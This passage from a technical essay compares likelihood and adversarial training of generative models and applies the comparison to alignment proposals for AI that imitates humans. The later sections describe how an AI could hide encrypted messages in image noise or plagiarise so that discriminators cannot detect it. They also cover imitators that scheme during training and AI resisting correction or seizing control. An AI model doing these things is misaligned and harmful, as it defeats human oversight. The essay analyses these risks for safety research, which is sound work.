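The proof also depends on the recurrent network's ability to run for many steps between tokens. A standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, does a fixed amount of computation per token, so the construction does not directly apply to it. The comparison of two sizes is more general and works for any family of models in which adding a discriminator to a model produces another model in the family that is only moderately larger and slower.

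The discriminator only evaluates continuations of real text. The model builds on its own tokens within the k-token window, so the theorem covers errors that accumulate over those k tokens. It does not cover a long document in which the model continues its own writing throughout, which was the concern about exposure bias.

Small advantages can also add up over a long text. Suppose a discriminator flags 50 per cent of the model's 10-token blocks and 40 per cent of the human ones, an advantage of 0.1. It is right about a single block 55 per cent of the time. If the blocks are independent, counting the flags across all 100 blocks of a 1,000-token document identifies its source about 84 per cent of the time.

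Averaging over positions also hides faults concentrated in one kind of text. In Cao and Vempala's example, the training data are mathematical derivations that a small network can check. If the derivations are all correct, an advantage of at most 0.1 means that the model makes mistakes in at most a tenth of its windows. But if derivations make up 5 per cent of a mixed collection, the model could get all of them wrong and stay within the limit. To keep the advantage below 0.1 on a kind of text that makes up 1 per cent of positions, ε would have to be 0.001, and the threshold for improvement would shrink to 0.000000025 nats per token.

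Finally, the theorem is about the average loss over the true distribution, while developers minimise the loss on a finite sample. Cao and Vempala leave open how many training examples are needed.

I think the theorem explains well why likelihood training tends to remove detectable faults, including ones that span many tokens, but no one could use it to certify that a current model is free of them.

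### A bound from the excess log loss

An appendix to the same paper gives a simpler guarantee, with no limit on the discriminator's size and no assumption about how the model was built. For any next-k-token discriminator,

advantage ≤ √(k KL(p||q)/(2n)).

The proof applies Pinsker's inequality to the k tokens after each prefix and then averages. The factor k appears because each token belongs to as many as k overlapping windows. KL(p||q)/n is the excess log loss per token, so for k = 10, an excess of 0.002 nats limits every discriminator to an advantage of at most 0.1. At an excess of 0.2 nats, the bound reaches 1 and no longer restricts the advantage.

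This bound requires the total excess of the loss over the unknown entropy. The theorem about two model sizes requires only the difference between two losses, which is measurable, but it makes much stronger assumptions about training.

Even when every efficient discriminator has only a small advantage, the excess log loss can be large. If we reverse the roles in the earlier cryptographic example, the data are 200-bit outputs of a pseudorandom generator with a 100-bit seed, and the model produces uniformly random bits. The model's log loss is 139 nats, while the entropy of the data is at most 69 nats. No efficient discriminator can tell the data from the model's output. No efficient next-bit model can achieve a noticeably lower log loss either, because comparing its probabilities with the uniform ones would give an efficient discriminator.

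### Telling the discriminator the generator's probabilities

An adversarial method can also be made to train by likelihood. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, start from the formula for the best discriminator, p/(p + q). An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio. If the generator's probabilities q(x) are available, the discriminator can use them directly and learn only an estimate p̃ of the data distribution:

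D(x) = p̃(x) / (p̃(x) + q(x)), with p̃(x) = e^(−c(x))/Z.

Here c is a neural network, and p̃ is an energy-based model, which assigns lower probability to examples with higher "energy" c(x). In practice, this means subtracting log q(x) just before the discriminator's final step. The best discriminator then has p̃ = p regardless of the generator, whereas the best ordinary discriminator changes whenever the generator changes.

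Finn and colleagues prove that training this discriminator follows the gradient of the log loss of p̃. Z is too large a sum to compute, so the method estimates it from a mixture of real and generated examples, weighting each example by an estimate of how common it is in the mixture. The resulting method is the same as an existing algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an expert's behaviour to infer the objective the expert is trying to minimise.

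The match with exact likelihood training is only approximate, because the weights use p̃ in place of the unknown p. Treating the energy of each example as a separate parameter makes the difference visible. The exact gradient of the log loss with respect to c(x) is p(x) − p̃(x), while the discriminator's gradient is

(p(x) − p̃(x)) × q(x)/(p̃(x) + q(x)).

If the generator already matches p̃, the extra factor is one half everywhere, so the two gradients point in the same direction. But the factor is close to zero for examples that the generator hardly ever produces. If p̃ gives outcome C a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the generator produces C one time in a million, the correction to C is 50,000 times weaker than in exact likelihood training.

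In this scheme the generator minimises KL(q||p̃), the reverse of the direction used in maximum likelihood training. This loss penalises implausible outputs heavily and omissions lightly. If p̃ is accurate and the generator assigns zero probability to 1 per cent of the data, its loss rises by only 0.01 nats, although KL(p||q) is infinite.

Finn and colleagues see this as an advantage when the generator is too weak to represent all the data. The generator would cover fewer clusters but produce less implausible output, like the single Gaussian fitted to several clusters. They also point to robotics, where training a robot by likelihood to copy an expert's actions often fails because small mistakes compound, as in exposure bias. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

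They also note that SeqGAN's discriminator ignored the generator's probabilities even though they were available. Zheng and colleagues later fine-tuned image models with a method that does use these probabilities. At β = 1, its discriminator is the one above, with p̃ replaced by the model in training and q by a frozen copy of that model. The probabilities of autoregressive image models already add up to one, so the method doesn't need to estimate Z for them. It also doesn't fit a separate generator in the reverse direction.

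## What can likelihood not do that a discriminator can?

Likelihood training requires a model whose probabilities can be computed, but some short programs can produce data that no efficient model can predict one token at a time.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

A program can easily write documents that say "The prime factors of m are a × b", where a and b are random 100-digit primes and m is their product. It draws random 100-digit numbers until two pass a primality test (about one in 230 does), then multiplies those two and prints the sentence. But a language model has to write m before the factors. Its next-token probabilities depend only on the text so far, so it can't choose a and b in advance and store them, and it has to factor m to finish the sentence correctly.

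Cao and Vempala assume, as cryptographers commonly do, that no efficient algorithm can factor more than 1 per cent of such products once the primes are long enough. Under this assumption, the total variation distance between the real documents and the output of any efficient left-to-right model is at least 0.99. A discriminator can detect the difference by multiplying a by b and comparing the result with m. This result doesn't contradict their theorem about next-token prediction, because that theorem allows the model to take exponential time.

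Log loss does reflect the failure. A model that can't factor has to spread its guess for a over roughly 10^97 primes, which adds about 220 nats to its loss on each document. But likelihood training can't remove that loss from an efficient left-to-right model. A discriminator's score doesn't require the generator to work from left to right, so an adversarially trained generator can choose the primes first. Rewriting the data as "a × b = m" would also help, since a language model could in principle write that without factoring anything. If a user supplies m in the prompt, however, every kind of generator has to factor it.

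Choosing the factors first works even when m has to be a uniformly random number. *Generating Random Factored Numbers, Easily* (Kalai, 2003) gives a four-line method for numbers up to N. It picks a random number from 1 to N, then one from 1 to the number just picked, and so on until it reaches 1. It then multiplies the primes in this sequence. If the product is at most N, the method outputs it with probability product/N. In all other cases it starts again. With N = 100, the sequence 70, 14, 7, 3, 3, 1 contains the primes 7, 3 and 3, so the method outputs 63 with probability 0.63. Before the last step, the probability of each product is proportional to 1/product, so the last step makes all numbers up to N equally likely. Generating a 200-digit number this way takes a few hundred thousand primality tests, which is feasible, whereas factoring a random 200-digit number is often not.

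### Generators and evaluators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two ways for a program to represent a distribution. A generator turns random bits into examples that occur with the right frequencies. An evaluator takes an example and returns its probability. Tewari notes that unlimited computing power makes them interchangeable. For instance, one can find an example's probability by running a generator on every possible seed (string of random bits) and counting how many seeds produce the example, but a 200-bit seed would require 2^200 runs.

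A language model generates text and evaluates it, and it must also give the probability of every next token. The factoring documents show that this last requirement goes beyond the other two. A finished document is easy to score, because once we have checked that a and b are primes and that their product is m, the probability depends only on how many 100-digit primes there are. The hard part is computing the next-token probabilities along the way. If the documents contained only m, even finished ones would be hard to score, because the probability is above zero only if m is a product of two 100-digit primes, and we know of no efficient test for that.

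Kearns and colleagues prove that some very simple generators have no efficient evaluator, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their generators consist of a single layer of OR gates, each of which outputs 1 if at least one of its few random input bits is 1. For certain outputs, finding the probability amounts to counting the ways to set a row of bits so that every pair on a list includes at least one 1. This counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

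Even so, an efficient algorithm can learn these generators exactly from samples. A gate with three inputs outputs 0 an eighth of the time, so the algorithm can infer the number of inputs from the frequency of zeros. Two such gates are both 0 one time in 64 if they share no inputs, one time in 32 if they share one, and one time in 16 if they share two. The algorithm reconstructs the circuit from many such comparisons. The reconstructed circuit has zero KL from the data, but no efficient program can compute its log loss on an arbitrary set of examples.

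In *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, Naor shows that the reverse can also happen by constructing distributions that are easy to score but hard to sample. Anyone can compute the probability of an outcome from public information, but producing a valid outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function, which is thought to be infeasible without a secret key. Digital signatures have the same asymmetry, since anyone can verify them but only the key holder can sign. Adversarial training doesn't help with such data, because under the same assumption a generator without the key can't produce valid outcomes, however easily the discriminator detects invalid ones.

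*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes a case in which a sampler can be used to compute next-token probabilities. A sampler is monotone if its outputs run in alphabetical order as its random seed, read as a number, increases. The seeds for all texts that begin with a given prefix therefore form a consecutive block. Two binary searches find the ends of the block, and its length divided by the number of possible seeds is the probability of the prefix. With a 1,000-bit seed, each search runs the sampler about 1,000 times. The probability of a next token is the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the prefix alone. An efficient monotone sampler for the factoring documents would therefore make it possible to factor m efficiently, so presumably no such sampler exists.

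### Scoring a model that makes hidden choices

A likelihood-trained model can also make its random choices before it writes. In the scheme in *a possible training procedure for human imitators*, the model draws hidden data A, and a fixed function f turns A into the text. For the factoring documents, A would be the two primes. For sentences that follow a grammar, A would be the parse tree, and f would read off the words.

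The probability of a text x is now the sum of q(A) over every A with f(A) = x, and there are usually far too many to add up. Training therefore uses a second model, a guesser, which sees x and proposes values of A that would produce it. Write g(A) for the probability that the guesser proposes A. Averaging q(A)/g(A) over the guesser's proposals gives

Σ g(A) × q(A)/g(A) = Σ q(A),

where the sum covers only the values of A that the guesser can propose. The average equals q(x) if these include every A that fits, and it is too low if some are missing. Estimating q(x) in this way is called importance sampling. The variational bound, used in variational autoencoders, takes the logarithm before averaging. An average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so

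E_g log (q(A)/g(A)) ≤ log E_g (q(A)/g(A)) ≤ log q(x).

Suppose a program rolls two dice and prints only their product. The product is 12 for the rolls (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2), so its probability is 4/36 and its log-probability is −2.20. A poor guesser proposes (3, 4) three quarters of the time and (4, 3) one quarter of the time, and never proposes the other two. With this guesser, importance sampling gives ln(2/36) = −2.89, and the variational bound is −3.02. Tewari shows that the error of the variational bound is exactly the KL divergence from the guesser's distribution to the true distribution of A (the rolls) given x (the product), which is 0.82 nats here.

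Both bounds therefore favour computations that *generative adversarial models informed by arguments* calls "reversible": someone who sees the output can guess the random choices behind it. The factoring documents are reversible because the guesser can read a and b off the page, so hidden choices solve the original problem. If the documents contain only m, the guesser has to factor it and will almost never propose a pair that fits, so even a perfect generator gets almost no credit. The same generator would satisfy any discriminator, since its output is exactly right. But a discriminator might also accept a generator that multiplies three large primes instead of two, since it may be unable to tell the difference.

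The OR gates cause a milder problem. Turning on all the switches always works, so finding one valid setting is trivial, but a guesser that covers only a few of the valid settings gives a bound that is far too low.

Recent work applies the variational bound to language models that reason before they answer. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) treats the reasoning as the hidden data and lets the guesser see a correct answer. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) explains that this helps because the model's own reasoning seldom leads to the right answer on a hard question, so most samples are wasted without the hint. The bound includes a penalty for reasoning that the model would be unlikely to produce without seeing the answer. The paper warns that this penalty doesn't make the guesser cover all the reasoning that is likely under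 the model, so the bound can still be too low. With a good enough guesser, the same approach could estimate the likelihood of the human bug fixes in the VARL experiments, which came without reasoning.

None of this gives a general guarantee. *a possible training procedure for human imitators* says that its method may still be harder than adversarial training. According to *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, a generator that can imitate a person efficiently can earn a good discriminator score by doing so, but nobody has shown that the likelihood of whatever can be imitated efficiently can also be computed efficiently. The documents that contain only m suggest that this is not always possible.

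### An unknown floor

Since nobody knows the entropy of real text, a model can have a lower log loss than all its rivals and still be bad.

In Jessica Taylor's example on Arbital, a model imitates people who always solve Sudoku puzzles, but it can't solve them itself. A discriminator can detect this by checking whether every row, column and box contains nine different digits. The log loss shows only that the model assigns low probability to the solutions, and perhaps any model would.

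For an ordinary Sudoku, a careful developer could work out that the lowest possible loss on the solution is zero, because a proper puzzle has only one solution. The example is more convincing if people start with an empty grid and fill it in any way that follows the rules. There are about 6.67 × 10^21 valid grids, so if people chose each equally often, the lowest possible loss would be the entropy, 50.25 nats. A model that wrote a valid grid half the time and broke the rules the other half would have a loss of 50.95. Nobody would find that loss suspicious without knowing the entropy, but a discriminator would reject the invalid half of the model's grids. We know the entropy here only because mathematicians have counted the valid grids, and no one can count the sensible replies to an email.

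*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) shows that scoring generated samples by their probability under a model of real data can't reliably identify realistic ones, even if the model is the exact data distribution. If a simulated coin lands on 1 very slightly more than half the time, the most probable sequence of tosses is all 1s, so a broken program that only prints 1 would get the best possible score. Requiring a typical probability instead of a high one doesn't solve the problem, because with a fair coin every sequence of 1,000 tosses has the same probability, including 1,000 heads.

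Theis proposes a "universal critic", which takes the number of bits needed to encode a sample under the data distribution and subtracts the length of the shortest program that prints it. For 1,000 heads from a fair coin, the encoding takes 1,000 bits and the shortest program might take 100, which gives a suspicious score of 900. Genuine samples rarely score much above zero, because the probability that one scores k bits or more is at most 2^−k. This critic is a discriminator that compares the data distribution with every computable alternative, so it doesn't need retraining as the generator changes. But no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program, so Theis offers the critic as a guide for designing practical scores.

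### A model that is 99 per cent noise

The half-valid Sudoku model lost only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Theis and colleagues describe a more extreme case, which van den Oord and Dambre devised in 2015. Their model samples from a good image model 1 per cent of the time and emits noise the rest of the time. It gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its log loss is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher than the good model's.

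The likelihood-trained flow in the CIFAR-10 experiment had a loss of 3.54 bits per dimension. Replacing 99 per cent of its samples with noise would raise the loss to at most 3.542, which still rounds to 3.54, but a discriminator would tell the mixture from real images with at least 99.5 per cent accuracy.

The mixture can also make a model look better without improving it. If the noise is replaced with stored training images, 99 per cent of the samples look perfect, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.6 nats. This would fool any discriminator too small to recognise the stored images.

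Theis and colleagues don't conclude that likelihood is flawed. The noisy mixture would still be good at filling in missing parts of an image, because the visible parts make it almost certain that the image came from the good component. The same applies to text. Suppose the noise component picks random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so its loss on real text is 10.8 nats per token, while the good model's is 3. The odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of noise, but after two real tokens they are about 60,000 to 1 in favour of the good model. The mixture would therefore write well from a prompt of any length and fail only when it has to start without one.

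The example is also weak evidence about what likelihood training normally produces. If the share of noise were an adjustable parameter, gradient descent would quickly reduce it, since less noise would raise the likelihood of every real image. But the example does show that a developer can't infer the quality of a model's samples from its log loss.

### Matching the objective to the use

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, argues that the right objective depends on what the model is for. For compression, a model must give some probability to everything that may turn up, so KL(p||q) is the natural measure. It is the number of extra nats that a code based on q needs, and the 99 per cent noise would add less than a byte to each compressed image. But if people are going to look at the samples, Huszár recommends the opposite direction:

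KL(q||p) = −E_q log p(x) + E_q log q(x).

The first term measures how surprising the outputs would be to an observer who knows the data distribution. Alone, it would favour a model that always produces the most probable output, so the second term rewards variety.

The claim about perceived quality supports only the first term of KL(q||p), because someone who looks at one sample can't see how varied the others are. Unsurprising output can also be plainly unrealistic, as the all-1s sequence shows. KL(q||p) as a whole is still a sensible objective, since it is zero only when q = p. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL divergence in the same direction, with the reweighted distribution q* from earlier in place of p.

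KL(q||p) can't be computed from samples of the data, because it requires p(x) for the generated examples. Huszár therefore suggests changing the proportion of real examples given to the discriminator in adversarial training. If that proportion is π, the generator minimises a lopsided version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which behaves like KL(p||q) when π is close to 0 and like KL(q||p) when π is close to 1. The paper's text describes the proportions the other way round, which doesn't fit its formula. In the usual balanced version, where π = 0.5, the penalty for missing a kind of real example is at most ln 2 nats per occurrence. With π = 0.01, the limit is ln 100. Huszár did not investigate how the change affects training stability.

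Huszár also examines scheduled sampling, which tries to repair likelihood training without a discriminator. It addresses exposure bias by replacing some of the real words in the model's training prefixes with words the model generated. However, in the earlier example, where half the documents say "dogs bark" and half say "cats purr", always replacing the first word would make it unrelated to the real second word. The best strategy would then be to predict "bark" and "purr" equally often after either animal, so half the output would be "dogs purr" or "cats bark". Replacing only some of the words causes a milder form of the same error.

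Huszár went too far in concluding from this that nobody should use maximum likelihood to train a model meant to produce realistic samples, since language models trained that way now write convincing text. But developers usually lower the temperature or fine-tune the model with a reward, and both tend to remove implausible outputs and reduce variety, much as minimizing KL(q||p) would.

The two directions of KL are mirror images, as a few simple faults show. In each row, the model is otherwise perfect.

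| Fault | KL(p\|\|q), nats | KL(q\|\|p), nats | Accuracy of the best discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits 1 per cent of the data | infinite | 0.01 | 50.5% |
| Omits 99 per cent of the data | infinite | 4.6 | 99.5% |
| 1 per cent of outputs never occur in the data | 0.01 | infinite | 50.5% |
| 99 per cent of outputs never occur in the data | 4.6 | infinite | 99.5% |

The best discriminator detects what a generator leaves out and samples unlike the data equally well. Adversarial training is still prone to mode dropping, because the generator is scored only on the samples it produces. Training against a discriminator therefore penalizes a model for producing samples unlike the data, while likelihood training penalizes it for missing parts of the data. Hybrid training, as in the flow experiments, applies both penalties at once.

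## What does this mean for an AI trained to imitate a person?

In the mid-2010s, several AI alignment researchers proposed building an AI that does whatever a trusted person would do in its place. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explain the appeal in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the 2016 research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Writing human values down as an objective function looks impossibly hard, and a system that learns values from examples may learn ones that are similar to ours but differ in some case nobody has thought of. An AI that copies a person doesn't need a full statement of human values. If asked to find a cure for Parkinson's disease, it would reject a plan that damaged the biosphere, because the person would.

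Taylor and colleagues argue that an AI that correctly pursued the goal of imitating a trusted person would do no worse than that person would with the AI's capabilities. They consider a system that is given many questions and one person's answers to them, and must answer new questions as that person would. They want a statistical guarantee that it will eventually do so reliably, and they suggest adversarial training as one possible way to get it.

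### When the copy can't be exact

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, calls the simplest version a copycat. It predicts what its user would do and does that. According to Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the copycat's main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano still considers the idea seriously flawed, because most machines can't copy people exactly, and the closest copy they can make may be useless.

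His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks. A person stacks them in 3 seconds on 95 per cent of tries and knocks them over on the rest. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By many natural measures, it imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

One robot always fails to stack the blocks, while another fails 5 per cent of the time and otherwise stacks them slowly. KL(q||p) is 3.0 nats for the robot that always fails but infinite for the slow one, because the person never stacks slowly. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is also lower for the robot that always fails, at 0.59 nats against 0.66. The best discriminator detects each robot with 97.5 per cent accuracy, but it gives slow stacking a score of zero and failure a higher one, so a robot trained to maximise the score learns to fail. Likelihood training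 has the same problem. Both robots give fast stacking a probability of zero, so the loss is infinite. If adding a little noise makes the loss finite, the robot can reduce it further only by failing more often.

A discriminator that couldn't measure time would train the robot to stack the blocks slowly 95 per cent of the time, which is close to what the person wants. In this case a more powerful discriminator gives a worse result.

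### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano's solution, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the person behave in a way that the AI can copy. Hugh, a human overseer, supplies the real examples. Arthur, an AI, is the generator, and Eva, another AI, is the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanation of a given quality, and Eva tries to tell which of them produced each output. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but only in ways that still complete the task.

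The scheme differs from the method in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) because Hugh can change his behavior, whereas the expert's examples in that method are fixed. In the block example, Hugh would start stacking slowly, so Eva could no longer use speed as a clue and Arthur could succeed by copying him.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar case in a video game. Hugh, the person, sometimes collects a star, which Arthur, the AI, can't learn to do. Eva, the discriminator, learns the rule that any player who collects a star is human. Arthur then chases stars and may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as a person. Hugh can respond by finding out what rule Eva is using and no longer collecting stars, so that Eva has to look for another difference. This works only if Hugh can understand Eva's model by trial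 and error, by inspecting it, or through explanations that Eva learns to give.

The scheme can teach Arthur whatever can be done with the abilities Arthur and Hugh share, which may be less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, they share no way to move. In general, training fails if Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing a task into those Arthur can't manage and those Hugh can't manage. The scheme also assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, because otherwise Arthur could pass for Hugh without completing the task.

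Hugh may use AI assistants, so Arthur could in principle learn to do things that no unaided person can.

Christiano gives two reasons to expect this training to be safe. First, Arthur and Eva are rewarded only for their results in a guessing game, never for effects on the world, so training gives them no incentive to engineer a catastrophe. Second, Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it can infer that the action came from Arthur. Arthur therefore does better by avoiding such actions. The operators can also reject any action that Eva attributes to Arthur with high probability.

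Arthur has only a weak incentive to avoid catastrophic actions if they are rare. It receives a payoff of 1 when Eva guesses wrongly and −1 when she guesses correctly, so its average payoff is zero if it behaves exactly like Hugh. If one action in a million is catastrophic and Eva always recognises it, the average falls by only a millionth. A harmless difference, such as slightly unusual comma use, could easily lower it more. Likelihood gives no stronger incentive, since a model that assigns a millionth of its probability to actions Hugh never takes has an excess loss of about a millionth of a nat. Rejecting actions is a better safeguard because it can block each catastrophic action, however rare, as long as Eva recognises the danger before the action takes effect.

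Involving Hugh in every decision would take too much of his time, so in normal use most of Arthur's actions go ahead without him. Hugh and Eva play the game only for a few actions, which the system picks at random or because another AI suspects a mistake. Arthur chooses each action before it can know whether Hugh will review it.

### Faults that a discriminator can't see

Eva can correct only the faults it can detect. Taylor and colleagues point out that a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content trains the generator only to write grammatical answers. If someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, "4 grams" and "40 grams" are equally grammatical, so this discriminator gives them the same score. A discriminator with some medical knowledge would correct this fault. But even a discriminator much more capable than the generator can miss faults that are easier to commit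 than to detect.

Plagiarism is one such fault. An AI that writes novels could copy an existing one and reword it enough to defeat a text search. A reader who compared the two books would notice the copying, but someone would first have to find the original.

In another example from Taylor and colleagues, an AI generates pictures of cats. If the lowest-order bits of an ordinary picture's pixel values are random noise, the AI could replace them with an encrypted message to a third party. Without the third party's private key, a discriminator, however capable, can't distinguish the encrypted message from noise, for the same reason that it can't recognise the output of a pseudorandom generator. It therefore has to give pictures with and without messages the same score.

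Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives simpler versions of the problem based on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Suppose an overseer wants strings that the function produces from inputs beginning with 111. The overseer can't recognise such strings, but a generator can prove it has produced one by revealing the input. Now suppose the overseer wants strings that do not come from such inputs. A generator that picks a string at random has no short proof that it did so, while one that breaks the rule can withhold the input. Plagiarism and hidden messages are hard to police for the same reason, since there is often a short proof that an output is bad but no short proof that it is good.

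These examples show only that the discriminator fails to penalise a fault, not that training favours it. Ordinary training might well lead an AI to plagiarise, since copying can be the easiest way to produce a good novel. A hidden message doesn't help an AI pass for a person, so it would probably appear only if something else favoured it, such as a second reward or a goal the AI had already acquired.

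### Does likelihood training rule out hidden messages?

Taylor thought so. Arbital lists "No steganography problem" as an advantage of retrodiction, Taylor's term for scoring a model by likelihood. (Steganography means hiding messages inside other data.)

Suppose the noise in a real picture consists of 1,000 independent fair coin flips. The log loss is lowest when the model gives all 2^1,000 patterns the same probability, regardless of any message that could be sent, so the pattern it produces carries no message. If the model instead always encrypted a 100-bit message using 200 random bits, it could produce at most 2^300 patterns. Nearly every real picture would have a probability of zero, and the loss would be infinite. We could detect this fault from the loss without finding the key, because the loss depends on the probability the model gives to real pictures, not on how the generated ones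 look.

This argument holds at the exact optimum but weakens quickly away from it. A model that hides messages in 1 per cent of its pictures and is otherwise perfect has an excess loss of at most 0.01 nats, by the same calculation as for the model that was 99 per cent noise. Even if it hides messages in 99 per cent of its pictures, the excess is at most 4.6 nats. For comparison, the likelihood-trained flow model had a loss of about 7,500 nats per CIFAR-10 picture, an unknown part of which is entropy.

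Likelihood training still has an advantage because hidden messages take probability away from real pictures, so the gradient discourages them. A discriminator without the key doesn't. But a developer can't tell from the loss whether the messages are gone, and the loss doesn't penalize a model that sends them only in response to prompts unlike any in the training data. If the model samples hidden variables before it produces an output, training uses a bound on the likelihood, and the error in the bound may be larger than the 4.6 nats.

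Plagiarism is a different matter, because a model that overfits can lower its training loss by memorising the examples.

### Letting the discriminator see how the generator works

One possible remedy, proposed by Christiano and discussed by Taylor and colleagues, is to have the generator produce a report along with each output. For a story, the report might list the works that the story copies or refers to. The generator should receive a reward for an informative report even when the report exposes plagiarism and lowers the story's score. It isn't clear what kind of report would also reveal faults that the designers never considered. According to a comment on Arbital, combining the rewards for the output and the report could also lead the generator to choose outputs because they give it more to report.

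In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders considers cases where the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes one that would expose the fault. The overseer can then try hints at random and offset the low chance of detection with a large penalty. For plagiarism, the hints could be the titles of all published novels. With ten million novels, a check against a random one has a one in ten million chance of catching a copied story, so the penalty must be more than ten million times the benefit of copying. For a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, the multiple has 39 digits. A generator that learned only by trial and error would practically never experience either penalty, so Saunders has to assume that the generator can model the reward scheme correctly without being penalized first.

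Showing the discriminator a complete record of the generator's computation would expose the copying directly, but it would also let the discriminator win every round, even against a perfect imitator. The discriminator could just check whether the recorded computation leads to the output it is judging, and attribute the output to a person only if it doesn't.

Taylor looked for a way to give the discriminator logical information about the computation without physical information about the random bits behind a particular output. "This program copies its plots from published novels" is logical information. The proposal adds two agents, an adviser and a misinformer, who both know where the output came from and can inspect the generator's internal state. The adviser tries to help the discriminator guess correctly, while the misinformer tries to make it guess wrongly. The discriminator can question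 both of them, but doesn't know which is which.

If the generator has reworded a novel, the adviser can name the novel and point to the matching passages, which the discriminator can check without trusting the adviser. If a person wrote an original story, the misinformer can't produce a convincing accusation, because no matching novel exists. In the cat-picture example, the adviser can reveal the message and the random bits that the generator used to encrypt it. The discriminator can then repeat the encryption with the third party's public key and compare the result with the picture.

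But the adviser could also give the discriminator a complete record of the computation whenever the generator produced the output. To prevent the discriminator from telling the two sources apart, the misinformer would then need to forge an equally plausible record for each output that came from a person. It can do this only if the generator's computation is reversible, so that it can guess the random choices from the output. If the generator chose two large primes at random and printed only their product, the misinformer couldn't work out the primes, so the discriminator would recognize the generator's outputs even if they had exactly the right distribution.

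The variational bound also favours reversible computations, and Taylor was unsure whether the proposal differed much from a variational autoencoder. Both approaches make it harder to hide messages, but they exclude some generators that imitate the person perfectly.

### Would an indistinguishable imitator be safe?

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be easy to distinguish from a person. They conclude that imitation training aims at "a target that is fundamentally existentially safe: indistinguishability from humans".

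They also rebut six arguments for the opposite view. One comes from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations will probably learn to plan when it imitates them, but it may not learn to plan exactly as they do. For example, a person might plan only a limited time ahead, while the AI learns to plan without that limit. The AI might then seek power as a means to its goals. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters. Small errors in the imitation may be harmless, and developers could choose models less likely to learn planning.

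Cohen and Hutter reply that the training data would be strong evidence against unlimited planning. Even people who try very hard, such as those who spend hours on the wording of a paper, don't take over the world to ensure they succeed. A model that assigned a high probability to their doing so would predict their actions badly. Krueger has suggested in an online discussion that a neural network might learn planning in general before it learns the human limits on planning, with a dangerous period in between. The danger would depend on whether the network can affect anything outside its training during that period.

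Another of the six arguments concerns a model that imitates people during training in order to pursue its own goal afterwards. No discriminator that judged only its training behaviour would detect this. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a model must contain one part that predicts human behaviour and another, the schemer, that only approves those predictions during training. Since the schemer does not improve the predictions, they expect further training to replace it with something that does.

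Krueger has also debated whether a discriminator could make imitation safe. The argument for safety assumes that the person being imitated doesn't resist correction by others. If the imitator did resist, its actions would differ from the person's, and a discriminator could detect the difference. Even a fairly simple discriminator should detect an imitator that tried to seize an AI laboratory by force, since the person wouldn't do that. To detect subtler plans, the discriminator would have to be at least as capable as the imitator and have access to its internal state. Recognising a plan should then be no harder than devising it. Krueger replied that nobody should count on having such an idealised discriminator in the coming decades. The plagiarism and cat-picture examples support this doubt, at least for a discriminator with access only to the imitator's outputs.

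Cohen and Hutter also need a stricter kind of indistinguishability than anyone could measure. If the best discriminator has an advantage of 0.01, the imitator might still do something that no person would do in 1 per cent of cases, and even one takeover would be too many. A tester relying on observation alone would have to see about three million actions, none of them of this kind, to be 95 per cent confident that such actions occur less than once in a million times. The result would apply only to the kinds of situation tested. The case for safety therefore depends mainly on expecting a good imitator to keep behaving like a person in new situations.

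We don't know how people would behave in some of those situations. When Grilo (2024) shared *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett agreed with its conclusion but called the argument weak. He pointed out that nobody has ever been able to control all of humanity, so there is no historical data on what people would do with that ability. Barnett expects imitators to be safe because imitation probably won't make them that powerful. Grilo answered that few people would want to take large risks for ever more wealth, and that a good imitator would share this attitude and gain power only gradually. Barnett replied that he would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people wanted to acquire $10 trillion without broad consent, if they could. Geoffrey Miller objected that some people actively want humanity to die out, so an AI that imitated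 them could be an extinction risk.

A discriminator can't settle this disagreement, because no real examples exist of a person with that much power. The MIRI proposal answers Miller's objection by specifying a trusted person, but somebody still has to choose that person well. A language model trained on text from millions of people has no single trusted person to imitate.

### What further training changes

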